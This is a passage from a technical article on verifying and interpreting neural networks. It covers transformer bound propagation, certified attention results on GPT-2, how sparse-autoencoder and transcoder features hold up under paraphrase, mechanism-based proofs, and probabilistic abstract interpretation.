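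Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore give contradictory answers and both be correct, because one proved the property for the exact region and the other found a violation just outside it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software. If the output violates the property only after they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

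Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem, because the reference output is also rounded. Like ReluVal, PyRAT accounts for rounding in its limits, but its developers promise this only for ordinary processors, not graphics processors. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output their proofs, which would let other programs check them.

### Why transformers are harder

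Large language models are transformers. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each token has a query q, a key k and a value v, all computed from its current list of numbers, and the layer calculates

- a score for each pair of tokens: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query
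- a weight for each pair: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(aᵢₖ) over all tokens k)
- an output for each token: the sum of sᵢⱼvⱼ over all tokens j

The second step is called softmax.

A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives the wider range [−1, 1].

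Softmax creates another dependency, because the weights for each token always add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3, which is always at least 0.2 less than the first. If the intervals were treated separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5.

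Text also has no natural small region of inputs, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Researchers therefore usually vary the embeddings. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments on pretrained models, each number in an embedding could change by at most 0.001 or 0.002. That is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proofs don't cover changing even one word.

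A larger region can contain real alternatives, but it will also contain points that match no text. For the competition's text classifiers, for example, the designers paraphrased sentences, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around each group. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of the 1,080 cases, but a violation in a box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that converted the sentences into numbers.

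#### The largest results

The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalisation. Zhang and colleagues extended zonotopes to analyse GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The extended zonotopes can contain products of noise symbols, so they can represent the product of a query and a key exactly if no normalisation comes first. This removes the impossible negative values in our example, because e² lies in [0, 1] when e lies in [−1, 1].

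Most of their experiments test whether a token keeps attending most to the same other token, rather than bounding the model's output. The largest score always gives the largest attention weight, so a proof only needs to show that every other score minus that token's score stays below zero. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method proved this. "Withstood attacks" is the percentage in which no sample or attack changed the result. No sound method can prove a higher percentage, and the true limit may be lower because attacks can miss a change.

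| Model and layer | Allowed change | New method | Plain intervals | CROWN | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 90.9 |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

Only the first-layer results are strictly proven. For deeper layers, the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function, estimates the remaining error from samples, and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests, and they also describe a fully proven alternative. But on a small four-layer transformer, the proven error limit was at least 75 times the sampled one.

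The same applies to the results for GPT-2's actual output. Among the 20 leading candidates, the predicted next token stayed ahead in 45 of 50 cases. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it stayed ahead in 20 of 50. These are the largest results here for a language model's output, but they depend on the sampled estimate and cover only changes too small to replace a word.

Other designs may be easier to bound. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies models such as Mamba, which read text in order and update a memory after each token. If the update multiplies the memory only by nonnegative numbers, its effects can't cancel from one step to the next, and interval bounds stay exact over time. On models trained with interval bounds, these bounds certified 38.5–59% of documents against synonym substitutions, while a method that adds CROWN's lines certified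 9–48%. The bounds also give a proven limit on how much a distant token can matter. In Mamba models, the change to a token that was proven safe was typically 10 to 18 times larger at a distance of 1,024 tokens than at a distance of one.

### How researchers trace influence in language models

Verifiers can't handle a whole large language model, so researchers mostly use influence scores. They compute the gradient of the predicted token's score with respect to each input token's embedding, or remove part of the prompt and measure how the prediction changes. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. Removal takes a new run for every part, and it can miss words that matter only in combination, as QII did when it changed one input at a time.

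The same techniques work on a model's internal values. In causal tracing, researchers run the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it. They then repeat the corrupted run with one internal value copied from the original run, to see how far this restores the original answer.

An attribution graph shows how influence passes through a network's internal steps. In the graph for g at (6, 5), the neuron ReLU(x − y) receives +6 from x and −5 from y, so it contributes 1 to the output. The other neuron receives +5 from y and contributes 5. The graph shows that y influences the output along both paths, although its two contributions cancel. At (4, 5), the first neuron is off and the whole output comes from y through the second. A graph drawn at one point can therefore be wrong at another, and neither graph gives the output range.

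In a language model, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. Researchers therefore train replacement networks whose internal values, called features, are mostly zero and easier to label. A transcoder imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers:

output ≈ W₂ × φ(W₁ × input + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are constants set by training, and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. The features are the values of φ. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reproduces its own input. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published circuit tracing, a method that draws attribution graphs through such features. Each graph describes a modified model in which these networks replace the original layers.

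#### Do the features survive a paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested replacement networks for five open models with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters. They changed one word to a synonym, changed all the main words before a chosen position, or had another language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list, so two lists of 20 that share ten features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

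| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

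These are averages over all layers. In one example, the main features of a sentence described cultivating a pathogen, but swapping in a synonym made them describe workplace culture. Someone who used the features to screen for dangerous requests would have let the second version through.

Some of this change may be real, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-synonym changes, and an accurate replacement network should reflect that. The figures show that overlap can fall at least this far, but other paraphrases might lower it further. They also don't bound the range of the model's outputs.

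### Proving things about a network's mechanism

Ladner and Althoff also tried to prove how closely a replacement network matches the original layer. They fed both the same input and used a verifier to directly bound the difference between their outputs. This keeps track of the shared input, as does directly bounding the difference between two class scores. For the autoencoder in GPT-2's layer 1, the proven error in each coordinate was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases caused in the model. The proven error was larger in later layers, but attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

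Retraining one autoencoder to reduce the proven limit on its error lowered that limit by about 90%, and the average number of active features also fell by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay in the top 20.

These proofs cover a region of internal values that Ladner and Althoff built around sampled paraphrases, but they don't show that every paraphrase leads to a point in that region. To show this, Ladner and Althoff would have to carry the input region through all the earlier layers, where the bounds become too loose. They propose verifying each block separately and checking that its output region fits inside the next block's input region. For one layer of GPT-2, the regions they can handle are still about five times too small.

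#### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof. Suppose we want to prove that g returns the larger of two whole numbers between 1 and 100. We could run it on all 10,000 pairs, or we could use its mechanism, which depends only on whether the first neuron is on. The second proof has two cases and works for all positive numbers, but it would fail if we had misunderstood the mechanism.

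*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers, and proves lower bounds on its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that these proofs rely on properties people worked out by hand for that particular model. A trained model also rarely follows a simple mechanism exactly, so a compact proof has to allow for the parts the explanation leaves out, which weakens the guarantee.

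Later work uses verifiers to test claims about circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit is like a sufficient explanation made of neurons instead of inputs. To test one, we remove everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same, or close enough, throughout a region. For example, g is a circuit of Bollig's three-neuron network wherever y is positive. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 method by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that finds circuits with provable guarantees in vision models.

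Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier published claim that two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, find repeated words. On 60 new sentences with a repeated name, head 0.10 attended to the expected word every time and head 0.1 did so on 36. When the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified head 0.10 on all 60 sentences but head 0.1 on only one. Head 0.1 is probably much less stable. A missing certificate doesn't prove that attention changes, but the method's first-layer bounds were generally close to what attacks found.

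Another experiment shows that a gradient at sampled points can mislead people about a component's role. A transformer with 1,218 parameters had two heads, and removing either one left its accuracy at 100%. The gradient was about 50,000 times larger for head 1, which suggested removing head 0. But the certified limits showed that head 0's attention varied more within the region, and under attack it changed 3.7 times as often as head 1's. The model kept 100% accuracy under attack without head 1, but its accuracy fell to 90% for the larger changes without head 0.

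Across 20 training runs, choosing which head to keep based on certified limits gave an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% when using gradients. The two methods chose different heads in only eight runs. To choose using the limits, the researchers also had to know that this task needs attention that follows the input. For another task, the more stable head might be the better one to keep.

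### Estimating distributions instead of worst cases

Someone interested in a network's usual behaviour may not need its full output range. The method in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) passes probabilities, rather than limits, through the layers. The user chooses how likely each input is. The method divides the possible values into groups, such as negative, zero and positive, and calculates how each layer moves probability between them.

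In one example, each of two inputs is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3, and both neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The sum is zero or less for 28 of the 49 possible input pairs and positive for the other 21, so both neurons are zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7. The next layer adds the two neurons, so the output can be as high as 12, but these two probabilities aren't enough to determine that maximum.

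Zhang and Wiklicky describe the result as an average case rather than a safe bound. The method loses information about exact values when it groups them, so it assumes that all values within a group are equally likely. As with QII, a very narrow spike in the output would hardly affect the result.

The dependency problem also arises here. In the example, the two neurons are always equal, so treating their probabilities as independent would give a 24/49 chance that one is positive while the other is zero, when the true chance is zero. Zhang and Wiklicky avoid this by keeping a probability for every combination of groups. With three groups per input, two inputs have nine combinations, but a 784-pixel image has about 10³⁷⁴.
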